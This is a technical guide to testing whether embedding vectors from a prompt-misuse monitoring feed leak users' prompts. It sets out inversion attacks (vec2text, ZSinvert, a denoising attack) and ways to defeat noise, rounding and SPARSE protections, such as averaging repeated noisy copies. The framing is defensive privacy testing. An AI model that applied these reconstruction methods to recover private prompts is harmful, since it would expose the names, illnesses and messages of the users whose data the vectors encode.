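Nobody seems to have published an inversion test on the vectors of a deployed monitoring system. Gill and colleagues published the closest design, but it is a proposal, and most of the attacks described so far ran on web passages, emails or public instructions. A company that wants to know what its own feed reveals has to attack the feed itself, in five steps:

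1. Sample prompts like the ones in the feed, grouped by length and type.
2. Turn them into exactly what the receiver would get.
3. Attack the result with a retrained inverter, a training-free search and a list of candidate texts.
4. Score names, numbers and other sensitive facts separately from overall wording.
5. Repeat the attack with shuffled vectors and with the language model alone, to see how much of the result is guesswork.

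### Choosing the test prompts

A company can test prompts from a public log, so that its staff don't have to read its own users' prompts to check the results. The log released with *WildChat* (2024) contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to publication in return for free access. It has since grown to more than 4.7 million conversations.

The best test prompts are those that the company's own misuse detector flags in such a log, because detectors differ in what they flag. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran two toxicity detectors on publicly shared conversations with five chatbots. One flagged 4.1% of users' messages and the other 2.9%. At those rates, a detector would flag about 30,000 to 40,000 messages in a million.

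Many prompts in a public log are near-copies of each other. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, grouped the story requests in WildChat by the short sequences of text they shared, and found 24,291 sets in which people had edited and resubmitted the same request. In 94% of cases the edited version was in a different conversation, so sampling one prompt per conversation would leave most of the copies in. If 300 test prompts came from only 50 such sets, the test would be closer to 50 independent trials than to 300. Taking one prompt from each set would avoid this.

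Public logs may also lack the details that matter most. Yan and colleagues removed names, phone numbers and email addresses from their collection before releasing it, so a test on the released text can't show whether an attack would recover them. The tester can insert invented names, account numbers and illnesses into some of the prompts and keep a list of them to score the attack against.

#### How long real prompts are

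Length strongly affects exact recovery, so the tester needs to know how many of the feed's prompts are short. Published averages are little help. For user messages in WildChat, *SnowballCost* (2026) gives an average of 154 tokens, while Yan and colleagues give 1,993, with a standard deviation of about 8,800. The two used different releases of the dataset, and a few very long prompts can raise an average a lot.

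Prompt length also depends on the type of chatbot. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that WildChat prompts are on average about ten times as long as prompts to chatbots that search the web. Yan and colleagues found that prompts averaged 33 tokens on Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, and 142 on ChatGPT.

Medians and proportions are more useful. *CASTILLO* (2025) reports them for ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people shared by link. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the messages of 1,058 paid participants who brought their own everyday tasks to 20 recent models.

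| Prompts | Length |
|---|---|
| Everyday tasks, Jin and colleagues | Half have 13 tokens or fewer |
| ShareGPT, *CASTILLO* | Half have about 65 tokens or fewer, and 95% have 1,400 or fewer |
| English WildChat, Deshmukh and colleagues | About 34% have fewer than 20 words |
| Story requests of at least 20 words in WildChat, Deshmukh and colleagues | Half have 114 words or fewer |

Jin and colleagues gave participants ten minutes per task, which may have encouraged short messages. Even so, a third or more of ordinary prompts seem to be under about 30 tokens, the range in which trained inverters recover the most text word for word. None of these figures covers flagged prompts, which could be longer because many jailbreaks put a request inside a long story.

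A practical way to group prompts by length is up to 32 tokens, 33 to 128, and over 128, because the published inverters were built for the first two ranges. Within each group, the tester should separate questions, drafting requests, code and pasted documents.

### Attacking what the receiver would get

The test vectors have to go through every step the real ones do. If the company replaces names with placeholders, cuts off long prompts, rounds the numbers or adds noise, the tester must do the same things in the same order.

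The inverter should then train on vectors that have gone through those steps, made from texts about as long as the test prompts. Every other trained part of the attack should use the same kind of data. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, for example, a model first removes noise from the target vector, and the corrector trains on guesses whose vectors have passed through the same model. The test prompts and their near-copies must stay out of the training data, or the inverter may simply reproduce memorized text.

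A weak search can make a feed look safe. When Seputis and colleagues tested 32-token passages, going from 20 to 50 rounds added only about one percentage point to exact recovery, but following several guesses at once then raised it from 59% to 94%. They advise adding rounds before guesses if computing time is short. However, they base this on BLEU, and the extra guesses made far more difference to exact matches. The tester should increase both until the recovery rate stops rising.

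A training-free attack is a useful check because a trained inverter can fail for reasons unrelated to the vectors. ZSinvert, the search method from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, took 30 to 90 seconds per vector on one GPU. At that speed, 300 vectors would take 2.5 to 7.5 hours.

For the candidate test, the tester makes a list of possible texts for each vector, such as one template filled in with 1,000 different names. Half of the lists should contain the right text. Those lists show how often the test finds the right text, and the others show how often it accepts a wrong one.

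### Scoring facts and checking for guesswork

Overall scores can lead to very different conclusions about the same attack. On the Enron emails, ZSinvert's token F1 was 64 with one encoder and 22 with another, but the yes-or-no judge found a leak in 86% of the emails with the first encoder and 92% with the second. Neither score measures how many names the attack recovered.

The tester checks the attack's output against the list of inserted facts. For each fact, the tester records whether the attack recovered it exactly, came close enough to pick out the right person from a staff list, or missed it. The tester also counts the wrong names and numbers the attack produced, because a receiver who gets ten names, nine of them invented, has learned much less than one who gets a single correct name.

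As with attribute inference, the score should compare the attack with what someone would have guessed beforehand. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) does this for edited text by measuring how much a guesser's confidence in the true answer rises. It also warns that a scoring rule can count misdirection as removed information. Suppose a company swapped "he" and "she" in every prompt before embedding it. An attack that took the pronouns at face value would usually get the user's sex wrong and score below chance, but anyone who knew about the swap could reverse it. The tester should therefore score the attack as an informed receiver would use it, and set the scoring rules before seeing the results.

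#### Shuffled vectors and the language model alone

Two controls, both missing from Elaasar and Lopes's study, show how much of a result is due to chance. In the first, the tester gives the attack the vector of a different prompt of the same length and type, then scores the output against the original prompt. In the second, the language model writes without any vector, using only what a receiver would already know, such as that the prompt is a complaint to a bank.

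The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Names recovered with the real vectors | With shuffled vectors | With the language model alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 1% | The vectors reveal names |
| 40% | 38% | 37% | The attack is guessing common names |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | The vectors reveal few names, or the attack is broken |

In the second case, the tester should repeat the test with rarer names. The result would not mean the feed is safe, since a candidate test could still confirm the guesses. In the third case, the tester should run the same attack code on a published benchmark where it ought to succeed, such as unprotected GTR-base vectors of 32-token Wikipedia passages. If it fails there too, the low score is not evidence about the feed.

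An experiment by Tragoudaras and colleagues shows how a control can change a conclusion. They tested whether encoders leak facts from their own training data. They took Wikipedia sentences that the encoders had trained on, replaced the names with placeholders, and embedded the result. They then checked whether an attack model assigned a higher probability to the original sentence than to a version with different names.

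When the researchers scored whole sentences, the original had an advantage of 8.9% with one encoder's vectors and 12.6% without them. The advantage therefore came from the original wording being more natural to the attack model, and isn't evidence of a leak. When they scored only the hidden names, the advantage was 28% with the vectors and 2% without them, which is evidence that the vectors leak information about the names.

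### Reading a result of zero

Suppose the attack recovers none of 300 test prompts. The true rate could still be about 1%. If the attack recovers each prompt with probability p, the chance of seeing no recoveries in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 trials, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. As a check, 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. At that 1% rate, a feed of a million prompts would expose 10,000.

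Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 trials with no recoveries. At the speed Elaasar and Lopes reported, that many trials of a modest vec2text attack would take about three and a half hours on one GPU. ZSinvert would take about three days at 90 seconds per vector.

The limit applies separately to each kind of prompt. If only 30 of the 300 prompts contained a full name and the attack recovered none of the names, the true recovery rate for names could still be as high as about 10%. The limit also covers only the attack the tester ran, so a stronger attack might succeed on the same vectors.

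A single average can hide a serious leak in one category. Elaasar and Lopes's five exact-match rates for OpenAI's encoder average 23%, but the rate for health was 47.4%, so the average would mislead a company whose users mostly ask about their health. An average within a category can also hide one user's leaked diagnosis among hundreds of harmless failed reconstructions. The tester should report each category separately and have somebody read the most damaging reconstructions in full.

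### Estimating the number of exposed prompts

A test gives rates, and a decision usually needs a number of people or prompts. A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

exposed prompts = N × w × s × r

Suppose a company shares the vectors of N = 100,000 flagged prompts. It has flagged 10% of them wrongly (w), and 30% of those are short (s). These three inputs are hypothetical. The fourth, r, is the 24.5% exact-match rate that Elaasar and Lopes measured on general instructions with OpenAI's encoder. The receiver could then recover this many innocent users' prompts word for word:

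100,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.245 = 735

Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

| Input | Low value | Prompts recovered | High value | Prompts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompts | 10,000 | 74 | 1,000,000 | 7,350 |
| Share flagged wrongly | 1% | 74 | 97% | 7,130 |
| Share that are short | 5% | 123 | 60% | 1,470 |
| Exact-match rate | 6.0% | 180 | 47.4% | 1,422 |

The 97% is a realistic possibility because innocent prompts caused that share of the alarms in the earlier example, which used NVIDIA's error rates and assumed one attack per thousand prompts. The exact-match rates are the lowest and highest that Elaasar and Lopes measured across their encoders and categories.

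With the feed held at 100,000 prompts, the estimate falls to 3 prompts if the other three inputs all take their low values and rises to about 27,600 if they all take their high values. A company therefore can't use the figure of 735 for its own feed. It should first measure its own false-alarm rate and prompt lengths, which takes little effort.

The 24.5% may also be wrong for a particular feed. It comes from English instructions in a narrow range of lengths, while a "short" prompt in a real feed could be a single word or two full sentences. Innocent prompts that trigger an alarm are also unusual because they resemble attacks in some way, and nobody has measured how well an inverter recovers them. A determined receiver would probably recover more by searching longer. A different encoder, or a protection applied to the vectors, could lower the rate.

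The estimate also counts every long prompt and every nearly correct reconstruction as safe. Counting recovered names separately corrects some of this. If 2% of the 10,000 wrongly flagged prompts contained a full name, and the receiver recovered names as often as Morris and colleagues did from short clinical notes (89%), it would learn 178 names. Many of them could come from prompts that the first estimate counts as safe.

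### Long conversations and repeat users

A long text is hard to recover word for word from a single vector, but its topic can still be recovered. *Rep2Text* (2025) measured this with a related kind of vector, the one a language model computes internally for the last token of a text. As the texts grew from 16 to 128 tokens, the ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many single words were recovered, fell from 0.46 to 0.30, and it was the same at 256 tokens. Scores for names and sentence structure kept falling, but the score for topic was still 0.68 out of 1 at 256 tokens.

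Splitting the text removes much of this protection. Engineers cut documents that exceed an encoder's maximum length into chunks and embed each one separately (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). A 1,000-token conversation split into 32-token chunks becomes 32 vectors, each encoding text of the length at which inverters work best.

Chunks are usually longer than that, and they often overlap so that a sentence at a boundary stays whole in at least one chunk. *Search Is Not Retrieval* (2025) uses chunks of about 150 tokens and starts a new one every 100 tokens. A 1,000-token text then produces ten vectors, and about half of its tokens are encoded in two of them.

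An attacker gets two chances to recover any text that two neighbouring chunks share. If an attack recovers a certain name from one vector with probability q, and its failures are independent, it recovers the name from at least one of two vectors with probability 1 − (1 − q)². With q at 30%, that is 51%. The real figure would probably lie between 30% and 51%, since a name that is hard to recover from one chunk is likely to be hard to recover from the next. The attacker could also use the overlap to check its reconstructions, because correct reconstructions of neighbouring chunks have to agree on the tokens they share.

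Overlap may not help the monitoring. In a search test on long documents, *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) found that overlapping 1,024-token chunks by 256 tokens lowered the average score from 81.9 to 70.8, while an overlap of 512 tokens gave 80.8. The test did not involve misuse detection, but a company has reason to check whether its detector works as well without overlap.

#### Several prompts from one person

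If each message in a conversation gets its own vector, the risk to the user grows with every message. Suppose all of the messages are short and the receiver has a 24.5% chance of recovering each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of recovering at least one of n messages is 1 − 0.755ⁿ, which is 57% for three messages and 94% for ten.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found a median of three exchanges per conversation on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and one on Perplexity. Conversations with ten exchanges are less common but not rare. In the original WildChat data, 3.7% of conversations had more than ten.

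A receiver can also use earlier messages to interpret later ones. Jin and colleagues found that 57% of users' messages extended or built on an earlier request. A follow-up such as "make it sound less angry" reveals almost nothing by itself, but it reveals more to a receiver that has already recovered a complaint about a named manager. Some systems might instead embed the whole conversation again after every message. The first vector then covers only the opening message, and a receiver that recovers that message knows how every later text begins.

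Removing user and session codes makes a person's prompts harder to link, but a receiver may still be able to link them. Deshmukh and colleagues linked edited story requests across conversations using only text similarity, and near-copies of a prompt would usually have similar vectors too. Some groups of linked requests came from several internet addresses. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute this mostly to one person using different networks, although strangers can also share a template.

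Linking texts on different subjects depends more on names and other personal details. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) tried to match Enron emails to the right person among 3,697. A simple comparison of unaltered text put the right person first 72% of the time. After software replaced the names it found, the simple comparison succeeded 0.9% of the time and an attack trained for the task succeeded 3.9% of the time, which is 146 times the rate of random guessing. Emails often include a signature, so the 72% is probably too high for chatbot prompts.

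A test that samples one prompt per user can't measure how much leaks across several prompts. The tester should also run the attack on whole conversations and count the users for whom it recovers at least one sensitive fact. If the sender adds fresh noise each time it shares a vector, the test should also include repeated prompts, because a receiver can average the copies to reduce the noise.

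## Adding noise to the vectors

The simplest way to protect a shared vector is to add random noise, usually called Gaussian noise when it is drawn from a bell curve. For each number in the vector, the sender draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it. The curve's standard deviation, σ, sets the typical size of the additions, and studies of embeddings usually use σ = 0.01.

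### How far the noise moves a vector

In a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, each number has a typical size of about 0.036, so an addition of 0.01 is fairly small. Together, the additions have a length of

σ√d = 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28

where d is how many numbers the vector has. With so many dimensions, random noise is nearly always almost perpendicular to the original vector. By Pythagoras, the noisy vector has a length of √(1 + 0.28²) ≈ 1.04, and its cosine similarity to the original is 1/1.04, or about 0.96.

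*Denoising-Aware Inversion* reports a measured similarity of 0.966 for the free encoder GTE-base but 0.918 for GTR-base. The formula gives 0.918 for vectors with a length of about 0.64, so the GTR vectors were probably shorter than 1. The same σ distorts a short vector more than a long one, so a sender has to judge σ against the length of its own vectors.

Noise of this size hardly affects a search. Only the part of the noise that points from one text towards another can change which of the two a vector is closer to, and that part has a typical size of σ, however many dimensions there are. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos, so two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart. A system would confuse them only if the noise pushed one vector more than 0.1 towards the other, which is ten times σ.

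Unfortunately, the same arithmetic applies to a candidate test. In the earlier example, the warning letters to Daniel and Danielle Okafor had a similarity of 0.981, so a receiver with both names on its list would almost never confuse them at σ = 0.01. But the noise lowers the right text's score from 1 to about 0.96, so the receiver has to accept the best candidate and can't be as sure that the list contained the right text.

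### Why search survives and vec2text fails

Morris and colleagues added noise to GTR-base embeddings of texts cut to 32 tokens, then tried to recover the texts using vec2text with ten correction rounds. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The second and third columns below are calculated for vectors of length 1.

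| σ | Length of the noise | Similarity to the clean vector | Search quality | BLEU of vec2text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.9996 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

(The main text of their paper places the 10% fall in BLEU at a noise level of 0.1, but the appendix tables show that it happened at 0.001.)

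At σ = 0.01, search quality fell by 2% on average. On the Quora questions, where the task is to find duplicates, it fell only from 0.879 to 0.875. On Robust04, a collection of news articles, it fell by 6%.

Noise harms Vec2text much more because its corrector relies on small differences between the embeddings of the guess and the target. A guess with a similarity of 0.99 to the target is 0.14 away from it, which is half the length of the noise. The corrector then receives mostly noise, so it can't reliably improve the guess.

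Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five of the collections, with 1,000 queries and 1,000 documents from each, and found the same pattern. The BLEU scores were lower throughout, probably because these collections are harder to invert. They also warn that σ needs precise tuning, since slightly too much noise damages the search.

Both studies used an inverter trained only on clean vectors. Morris and colleagues say that training on noisy vectors might help an attacker, and that a low BLEU score doesn't rule out coarser inferences, such as which area of medicine a note concerns.

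### Removing the noise before inverting

*Denoising-Aware Inversion*, from August 2026, describes DAEI, an attack for someone who knows the vectors are noisy. The attacker can run the encoder only through an interface that adds fresh noise to every result, so the vectors for the target and the guess are both noisy. When the corrector subtracts one from the other, the two sets of noise combine to a length of about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for one. As the guesses improve, the real difference shrinks while the noise stays the same size, and the corrector starts adjusting its guesses to fit the noise.

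The researchers' solution is a denoiser, a small neural network that estimates the clean vector from the noisy one. The usual way to train one is to show it a noisy vector and penalise its distance from the clean original, which this attacker never sees. A result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, makes it possible to calculate the average penalty without the original:

|h(y) − y|² + 2σ² × div h(y) − dσ²

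Here y is the noisy vector and h(y) is the denoiser's output. The term div h(y) measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. It is the sum of the rates at which each output number changes with the matching input number. A denoiser that copies its input makes the first term zero, but its output changes as much as its input does, so the second term penalises it for passing the noise through.

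A very crude denoiser that multiplies every number by 0.93 shows that the formula works. If σ = 0.01, d = 768 and the clean vectors have length 1, the noisy vectors have an average squared length of 1.0768.

- The first term is 0.07² × 1.0768 = 0.0053.
- The second is 2 × 0.0001 × 768 × 0.93 = 0.1428.
- The third is 768 × 0.0001 = 0.0768, which gives a total of 0.0713.

Someone with the clean vectors would also calculate an average squared error of 0.07² + 0.93² × 0.0768 = 0.0713. An attacker can therefore tune a denoiser to minimize this error without seeing a clean vector.

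The attacker needs to know σ, but can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding any one text ten times and measuring how much the results vary.

The researchers trained the denoiser, then trained an inverter on its output, then adjusted the two together. Finally they trained a corrector that works with denoised versions of both the target and the guess. The training texts were up to seven million search questions, web passages and questions from Yahoo Answers. These are the results at σ = 0.01, on texts of up to 32 tokens:

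| Attack | GTR-base: BLEU | GTR-base: token F1 | GTE-base: BLEU | GTE-base: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text on vectors without noise | 62.5 | 86.6 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors | 13.5 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 32.2 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58.1 | 12.5 | 39.6 |
| DAEI | 48.8 | 77.2 | 31.5 | 63.4 |

On GTR-base, DAEI raised BLEU from 19.2 to 48.8, which the paper reports as a 154% improvement. The percentage is large partly because the starting score was low. DAEI's score was 78% of what vec2text achieved with no noise. The paper does not report exact-match rates or the number of names recovered.

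On GTR-base, the denoiser cut the squared error by only 29% and raised the similarity to the clean vector from 0.918 to 0.932. An inverter trained on the denoiser's output can evidently cope with much of the remaining noise.

The result most relevant to misuse monitoring comes from a collection of toxic prompts, published by Anthropic, that the inverter had not trained on. DAEI reached a BLEU score of 72, compared with 21 for vec2text trained on noisy vectors and 81 for vec2text without noise. Its token F1 was 88.8, almost the same as the 89.1 without noise. On news stories, its BLEU score was only 8, but vec2text scored only 10 even without noise. The news stories average about 61 tokens, roughly twice as long as the texts in the other collections.

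A sender would also gain little by picking a different σ between 0.01 and 0.02 for each vector. An attack trained for σ = 0.01 still scored 46 on GTR-base at σ = 0.015 and 40 at σ = 0.02.

#### Why a matching partner has it easier

A matching partner can run the encoder without noise, so its guesses have clean vectors and only the target is noisy. It can also embed public texts, add noise to the vectors itself, and train a denoiser on the pairs of clean and noisy vectors, so it doesn't need Stein's formula. DAEI's scores are therefore probably a low estimate of what a partner could achieve with similar effort.

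The search attack ZSinvert needs no training on noise, because noise lowers every candidate's similarity to the target by about the same proportion. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* reports tests in which the attacker had the clean encoder, as a partner would. With GTR, the token F1 was 54 both without noise and at σ = 0.01. With the other three encoders, it was between 50 and 60 at σ = 0.01, close to their scores without noise.

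*Denoising-Aware Inversion* reports much worse results for ZSinvert at σ = 0.01, with a token F1 of 15 on GTR-base and 12 on GTE-base. The attacker in that test seems to have had only the noisy encoder, which may explain part of the gap. The two studies also used different texts, and neither ran ZSinvert on shuffled vectors.

### What differential privacy would require

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit that holds for every attack, including those nobody has tested. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, define the local version, in which the sender randomises each item before sharing it. A method M has a privacy budget of ε if, for any two prompts x and x′ and any set of outputs O,

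Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

With ε = 1, no output is more than 2.7 times as likely for one prompt as for another. A receiver who thought two prompts equally likely could be at most 73% sure of one of them after seeing the output. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the receiver could be up to 99.995% sure.

To find out what σ = 0.01 guarantees, take a prompt with the clean vector z and some other prompt with the vector z′. The privacy loss is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the noisy vector y is under the true prompt than under the other one. For Gaussian noise, it is

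(|y − z′|² − |y − z|²) / (2σ²)

On average, the squared distance from y to the wrong vector exceeds the squared distance to the right one by D², where D is the distance between z and z′. The mean privacy loss is therefore D²/(2σ²). Two vectors of length 1 can lie as much as 2 apart, which gives

2² / (2 × 0.01²) = 20,000

The loss varies from one draw of noise to the next by only about D/σ, or 200. (Gaussian noise sets no absolute ceiling on the loss, so its formal guarantees let the loss exceed ε with some tiny probability. That allowance is no help when the average is 20,000.)

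Vectors of real prompts rarely point in opposite directions, so the worst case may seem unfair. But the loss is also large for prompts that resemble each other:

| Similarity of the two prompts | Distance | Mean loss at σ = 0.01 | Mean loss at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 200 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 10 | 0.1 |

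At σ = 0.01, the noise gives meaningful protection only to prompts that are almost identical. Reducing the worst-case mean loss to 1 would require a σ of about 1.4. The noise would then be 39 times as long as the vector, making the result unusable for search or classification.

Differential privacy works better for statistics about many people, such as the group centres in private clustering, than for a single shared vector, which depends entirely on one prompt. One prompt barely changes a group statistic, so a little noise hides its effect.

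#### Averaging away the noise

The guarantee weakens further each time the sender releases the same text with fresh noise. If a receiver averages k noisy copies of one vector, the result has only 1/√k as much noise as a single copy. Averaging a hundred copies at σ = 0.1 therefore gives the same noise level as one copy at σ = 0.01, where DAEI works well. The privacy budgets also add up, so a hundred releases at ε = 0.1 together guarantee only ε = 10.

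Copies can build up unintentionally. A sender might export the same week of flagged prompts twice, or send them to two partners who then pool their data. Many users might also paste the same jailbreak or template. The receiver has to recognise which vectors belong together, but this is easy at σ = 0.01 because two noisy copies of the same text still have a similarity of about 0.93.

A sender can prevent an attacker from averaging out the noise across repeated releases of the same prompt by drawing the noise once and reusing it. It could store the noisy vector, or use a secret key to compute the noise from the text, so that the same text always gets the same noise. Anyone who sees the vectors could then tell which prompts are identical, which may be acceptable because a matching system needs to find repeats anyway. But prompts that differ by a word or two would still get separate noise, and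 averaging their vectors would reveal what they have in common. Randomised response, which protects a code by flipping some of its bits at random, has the same weakness when the sender chooses new bits to flip for each release.

### Putting more noise on sensitive dimensions

Ordinary noise treats every number in the vector alike. Tsai and colleagues argue that this is wasteful if the sender mainly wants to hide certain things, such as names or illnesses. Their method, SPARSE, puts most of the noise on the dimensions that respond to those things:

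1. The sender lists the words to protect. Tsai and colleagues call such a list a privacy concept.
2. It collects sentences that contain these words and makes a copy of each sentence without them.
3. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the two sets of embeddings, together with a mask that gives each dimension a weight from 0 to 1. A penalty pushes the mask to use as few dimensions as possible.
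4. It adds noise to each vector in proportion to the square root of each dimension's weight, after rescaling the weights so that they average 1.

Learning the mask from 10,000 sentences took 25 minutes, and adding the noise takes a fraction of a millisecond per vector.

#### What the guarantee covers

SPARSE satisfies a looser kind of differential privacy, in which the limit depends on the distance between the two prompts. The factor is e^(ε × distance) instead of e^ε, so similar prompts stay hard to distinguish while very different ones may not. An ε of 10 therefore doesn't mean the same thing here as in the standard definition.

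SPARSE also measures distance in an unusual way. It divides the squared difference in each dimension by that dimension's weight before summing, so differences in lightly protected dimensions count for more. Tsai and colleagues say that the guarantee matches that of even noise up to constant factors, but the constant can be very large. A dimension that the mask leaves out keeps a weight of only 0.000001, which multiplies its contribution to the distance by 1,000. If two prompts differed only in such dimensions and were 2 apart in ordinary distance, an ε of 10 would allow a privacy loss of 10 × 2 × 1,000 = 20,000, as much as plain Gaussian noise at σ = 0.01.

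The published values of ε are also hard to reconcile with the search results. The paper's recipe draws noise with an average length of d/ε before stretching it, which is about 77 for 768 dimensions and ε = 10. Noise that strong would overwhelm a vector of length 1, yet the protected vectors still did well on search tasks. Either the vectors were much longer than 1 or the noise was much weaker than the recipe implies. A company that wanted to rely on a formal guarantee would have to calculate its own.

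#### How well it worked

Tsai and colleagues attacked the protected vectors with vec2text, retrained on the noisy vectors of each method. They counted the share of sensitive words that turned up in the reconstructions and compared SPARSE with even noise at the same ε. Usefulness is search quality on a scale of 0 to 100 for the Quora questions and for FiQA, a collection of financial questions. For STS12, a set of sentence pairs, it is how closely the similarities agree with human ratings. These are the results for ε = 10:

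| Test set | Sensitive words recovered: no noise | Even noise | SPARSE | Usefulness: no noise | Even noise | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 60% | 22% | 19% | 74 | 61 | 65 |
| FiQA | 77% | 35% | 32% | 34 | 22 | 23 |
| Quora | 89% | 57% | 34% | 84 | 70 | 82 |

The Quora result is the most encouraging for a system that matches prompts because the vectors kept almost all of their search quality, but the attack still recovered a third of the sensitive words. The Quora set also contained only 90 different names of people, places and other entities, so it doesn't test how well SPARSE hides a long list of rare surnames.

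In clinical notes at ε = 10, SPARSE reduced the recovery of diseases from 70% to 18% and of patients' sex from 88% to 28%. Guessing a patient's sex would be right about half the time, so the 28% doesn't show that sex was well hidden. It measures how often a word such as "male" appears in the reconstruction, and a classifier trained to infer sex from the noisy vectors might do much better.

However, on STS14, another set of sentence pairs, SPARSE leaked more than evenly spread noise at ε = 20 and above (for example, 14.7% compared with 11.2% at ε = 30).

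Recovery also depends on the choice of attack. On STS12 at ε = 10, vec2text recovered 19% of the sensitive words from SPARSE vectors, while a simple bag-of-words inverter recovered 30%. Without noise, vec2text did better than the bag-of-words inverter. None of the attacks used a denoiser, which made a large difference in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*.

#### What it leaves unprotected

Words not on the list get much less protection. When Tsai and colleagues protected the names of weekdays at ε = 10, the attack recovered 76% fewer weekdays and 46% fewer words of similar meaning, but only 12% fewer unrelated words. A sender that listed names and illnesses might leave a rare job title or a planned merger easy to recover. Chatbot users mention too many kinds of private matters to list. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses its advantage when the list becomes very broad. The method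 also offers no guarantee against membership inference.

Tsai and colleagues compare SPARSE with removing sensitive words before embedding. On STS12, removal lowered usefulness from 74 to 59, while SPARSE at ε = 20 kept it at 73. But at that setting the attack still recovered 37% of the sensitive words. Tsai and colleagues assume that removal leaves nothing to recover, which is generous because real software misses some names. Still, a sender mainly concerned about names would probably accept the loss of usefulness from removal.

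### When noise stops both the attack and the monitoring

In the 2023 test, noise at σ = 0.1 stopped both vec2text and search from working. ZSinvert still reached a token F1 of 30 to 38 at that level, though some of the matching tokens are probably due to chance. No published test between σ = 0.02 and 0.1 includes both a denoising attack and a measure of search quality, so some noise level in that range might block inversion and keep search usable.

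Noise at σ = 0.1 may also damage monitoring less than the collapse of search suggests. Morris and colleagues appear to have added noise to the query vectors as well as the stored ones, and two noisy copies of the same prompt have an average similarity of only 0.12. A monitoring partner would compare a noisy shared vector with clean vectors of its own prompts, so an exact repeat would have a similarity of about 0.34. If the encoder gives unrelated prompts a similarity of about 0.3 before noise is added, the repeat would still usually rank first among a million prompts. If it gives them 0.7, about 50 unrelated prompts would rank above the repeat.

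But any receiver that can still find a match can also test a guess, because both involve the same comparison. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, if the similarities of the other names were spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.95, then at σ = 0.1 about eight wrong names would, on average, score higher than the right one. The receiver couldn't be sure who the letter was for, but it could narrow the list to about ten people.

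Classification may tolerate noise better than matching. Huang, Hong and Wei (*DeepInvert*, 2026) attacked nine protections for prompts that users send to a hosted language model as one vector per token. For tasks that need detail, such as writing an answer, the protections that kept the model useful also left many of the words recoverable. For simpler tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a whole sentence, some noise-based protections limited recovery and still let the model do the task. A misuse classifier that returns only yes or no is closer to the simpler tasks, although a single vector for a whole prompt may behave differently. To test this, a sender could raise σ until its own classifier begins to miss attacks, then run a denoising attack and a candidate test with σ just below that level.

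## Rounded vectors and binary fingerprints

Quantisation means storing each number in an embedding with fewer bits. Engineers use it mainly to save memory and speed up searches. Although this rounding discards information, it doesn't prevent a candidate test, because the receiver can round the vectors of its guesses in the same way.

### Eight bits per number

Embeddings usually store each number in 32 bits. Seputis and colleagues rounded GTR-base vectors to 8 bits per number in two ways. Absolute maximum quantisation scales a vector so that its largest number becomes 127, then rounds every number to the nearest whole number. If the largest number is 0.127, the scale is 1,000, so 0.0364 becomes 36, which converts back to 0.036. Zero-point quantisation spreads the 256 available values evenly between the vector's lowest and highest numbers.

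They then ran the published vec2text inverter on the restored vectors. These are the results for the first method (the second gave almost the same scores):

| Collection | Search quality before | Search quality after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
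| SciFact | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

Seputis and colleagues say rounding destroys the fine detail an inverter needs but keeps the coarse relationships a search needs. However, the rounding error looks too small to do this much damage. In the example above, neighbouring values are 0.001 apart, so the typical error is 0.001/√12, or about 0.0003 per number. Over 768 numbers, this gives an error vector with a length of about 0.008. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.001 has a length of 0.028, and it lowered vec2text's BLEU score by only 10% in the 2023 test.

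The rounding error would be larger if one number in the vector were much bigger than the rest, because the scale depends on the biggest number. But even if a single number made up the vector's whole length, the typical error would be about 0.0023, less than a quarter of the σ = 0.01 noise that stopped vec2text.

The code that Seputis and colleagues released suggests another explanation. Its documentation calls these runs "weight quantization experiments", which would normally mean rounding the encoder's internal parameters. That could change the embeddings much more than rounding the finished vectors would. The paper's formulas are for rounding the vectors, so the label may just be a slip, but anyone who wants to rely on the result should repeat the experiment first.

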